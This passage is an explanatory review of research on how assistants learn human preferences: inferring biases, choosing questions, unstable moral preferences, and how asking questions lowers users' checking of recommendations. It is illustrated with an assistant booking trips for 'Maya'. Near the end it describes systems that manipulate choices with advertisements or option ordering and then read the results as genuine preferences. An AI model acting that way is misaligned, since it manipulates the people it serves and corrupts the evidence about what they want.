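Instead of assuming a particular bias, a program could try to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with 12 kinds of simulated people who moved around a grid to collect rewards. Some chose perfectly, some were short-sighted, tempted, overconfident or underconfident, and half of them also made random errors. The program inferred what each one valued and then planned on that basis. The score is the share of the greatest possible reward that this plan earned:

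| How the program modelled the person | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| neural network, assuming perfect choices | 67.0% |
| neural network, assuming random errors only | 79.7% |
| neural network, learning the bias from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| neural network, learning the bias from a near-perfect starting point | 86.4% |
| neural network, learning the bias with no starting point | 2.6% |
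| exact calculation, assuming near-perfect choices | 71.9% |

Learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the network only approximates planning, and this lowered its scores. For the six kinds of people who made no random errors, the exact calculation beat every network, scoring between 87.5% and 98.9%, even though its assumption was wrong for five of the six. With random errors it became unreliable, scoring as low as 8.7%. Shah and colleagues conclude that a practical system needs a middle way between assuming known human biases and learning from data.

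The 2.6% figure illustrates the identifiability argument. Without known rewards or an assumption that people choose fairly well, the program couldn't infer what they valued. Known rewards worked best on average, but the program had them for 7,000 tasks. Maya could provide similar information by saying what she wanted on particular trips, but she couldn't do that thousands of times.

### When selected questions do no better than random ones

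Choosing questions carefully doesn't always help. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of choosing questions for simulated people: picking pairs at random, picking the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate, and using a Bayesian method based on information gain. The simulated people answered up to 50 questions, and the score was the share of 1,000 new comparisons that the learned model predicted correctly.

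**Changing preferences.** In one set of tests, each person's preferences changed after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some narrowed to a single feature, some expanded from one feature to several, and some were replaced entirely. Before the change, both selective methods beat random questions. Afterwards, the Bayesian method usually recovered when options had five features. It regained its lead within about 10 questions after an early, mild change, and within 20 after a complete one. With ten features and a later change, both selective methods often did the same as random questions or worse for the rest of the session. They were still choosing questions based on answers that no longer applied.

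The program assumed that people choose by adding up weighted features. Some simulated people instead used if-then rules, gave a feature more weight when another was present, or relied on features the program couldn't see. When the mismatch was large, the questions the program selected did about as well as random ones. Maya's "train, except on long trips" is an if-then rule, so an assistant that looks only for weights could lose much of the benefit of choosing its questions well.

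**Noise.** The Bayesian method kept its advantage even at high noise levels when people judged the options consistently but sometimes made mistakes in their answers. It had almost no advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next.

These results don't show that watching is better than asking, because asking random questions is still asking. An assistant that only watched would also have a wrong model or outdated evidence, but it would keep getting new evidence without bothering anyone. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight and allowing more kinds of preferences, but point out that most such fixes require knowing the problem in advance.

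Real people's moral preferences do shift in some of these ways. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues analysed the choices of 404 people who decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

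Some participants relied more and more on their most important feature. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature, which resembles the simulations in which selecting questions helped least. Personal models had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were less stable than the median, both in their answers and in the models fitted to them, than for the 147 most stable. Because the study split people at the median, it doesn't show how common serious instability is. It also didn't test different ways of choosing questions.

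When someone comes to rely on one feature, their choices don't show whether they have worked out what matters or are just tired. An assistant should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues see this as a basic limit of learning from choices, and want systems to ask people for their reasons as well.

### What questions do to the person answering

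Questions can also change how carefully people check an assistant's recommendations. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, someone who needed a smart lock within a week and preferred to install it themselves might be recommended a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

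| | No questions | Two questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| accepted unchanged, correct recommendations | 61% | 76% |
| accepted unchanged, faulty recommendations | 39% | 52% |
| satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions asked for fewer changes to suit their tastes (11% of recommendations, down from 19%), presumably because the recommendations already suited them. But they were also more likely to accept a faulty recommendation. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in a part they had discussed with the assistant, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere.

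Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiment can't separate. Answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled, or people may relax when they see their own preference in the text. The results had no real consequences for the participants, so they might check a real purchase more carefully.

Asking is still worthwhile if it prevents enough errors. At these acceptance rates, an assistant that asks has to make at least a quarter fewer errors than one that doesn't, or its user will accept more errors overall (39/52 = 0.75). Telling Maya what the assistant is booking while she can still change it protects her only if she reads the message, and she may read it less carefully after answering a question. The assistant should therefore check each booking against her fixed requirements itself, especially for the parts of the trip it has just asked about.

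Asking about preferences may also change them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose, rate or price the same options. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference is itself an intervention. An assistant that looks for gaps in its knowledge will often ask about unfamiliar situations, such as Maya's first trip with a dog, where answering is most likely to create the preference she reports.

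Forming a preference while answering a question isn't necessarily bad. Maya may never have thought about how a dog would cope with a long journey, and a question gives her a reason to. Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will have some influence, but want people to endorse the resulting preferences on reflection. They note that schools and public health services already try to shape preferences. But the evidence that reflection makes preferences more reliable is limited. In Benjamin and colleagues' retirement experiment, revised choices agreed across sessions only slightly more often than first choices.

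A system that learns by watching people's choices can also influence those choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then treat the resulting purchases as proof that people like the product. Maya's assistant could do the same by always listing flights first and then inferring from her choices that she likes to fly.

### Watching first, then asking

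An assistant can combine the two methods by learning what it can from observed choices and asking only about the rest. Before each trip, the assistant checks whether all the preferences that fit Maya's past choices lead to the same booking. If they do, it makes that booking. If a gap or conflict in those choices could change the booking, it asks her, provided the answer is worth the interruption.

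Maya's first two bookings replaced two of the test questions needed to find the circumstance that mattered, which left only two to ask. The saving can be far larger when there are many features. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, also learning from corrections cut the limit from about 4,200 questions to 180, although part of that difference came from allowing for missing preferences.

These are worst-case limits from proofs, so they are a poor guide to how many questions a typical traveller would avoid. The assistant can also waste questions if observation first gives it a false belief, as the careless demonstrations with the coffee mug did.

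| | Observed choices | Selected questions | Watching first, then asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stakes | real, but only for trips Maya takes | imagined, but can cover rare and costly trips | ask before a costly booking that the record doesn't settle |
| cost to Maya | none, until the assistant books wrongly | time, and perhaps less careful checking | a few questions, when a trip requires them |
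| stability | each trip brings new evidence, but not the reason for a change | answers go out of date and can misdirect later questions | ask again when her bookings stop matching her answers |

If a mixed scheme works well enough that the assistant books most of Maya's trips, the assistant sees only whether she objects, not what she would have chosen. Her not objecting is weak evidence that a booking is right. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure of a booking, and Maya accepts right and wrong bookings as often as the participants who had answered questions accepted correct and faulty recommendations. If she accepts it, the probability that it is right rises only to 85%. If the assistant treated her acceptance as a choice she had made herself, with a 10% error rate, it would become 97% sure. The assistant should therefore occasionally show her two suitable options, without recommending either,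 and let her pick the one she will travel on.
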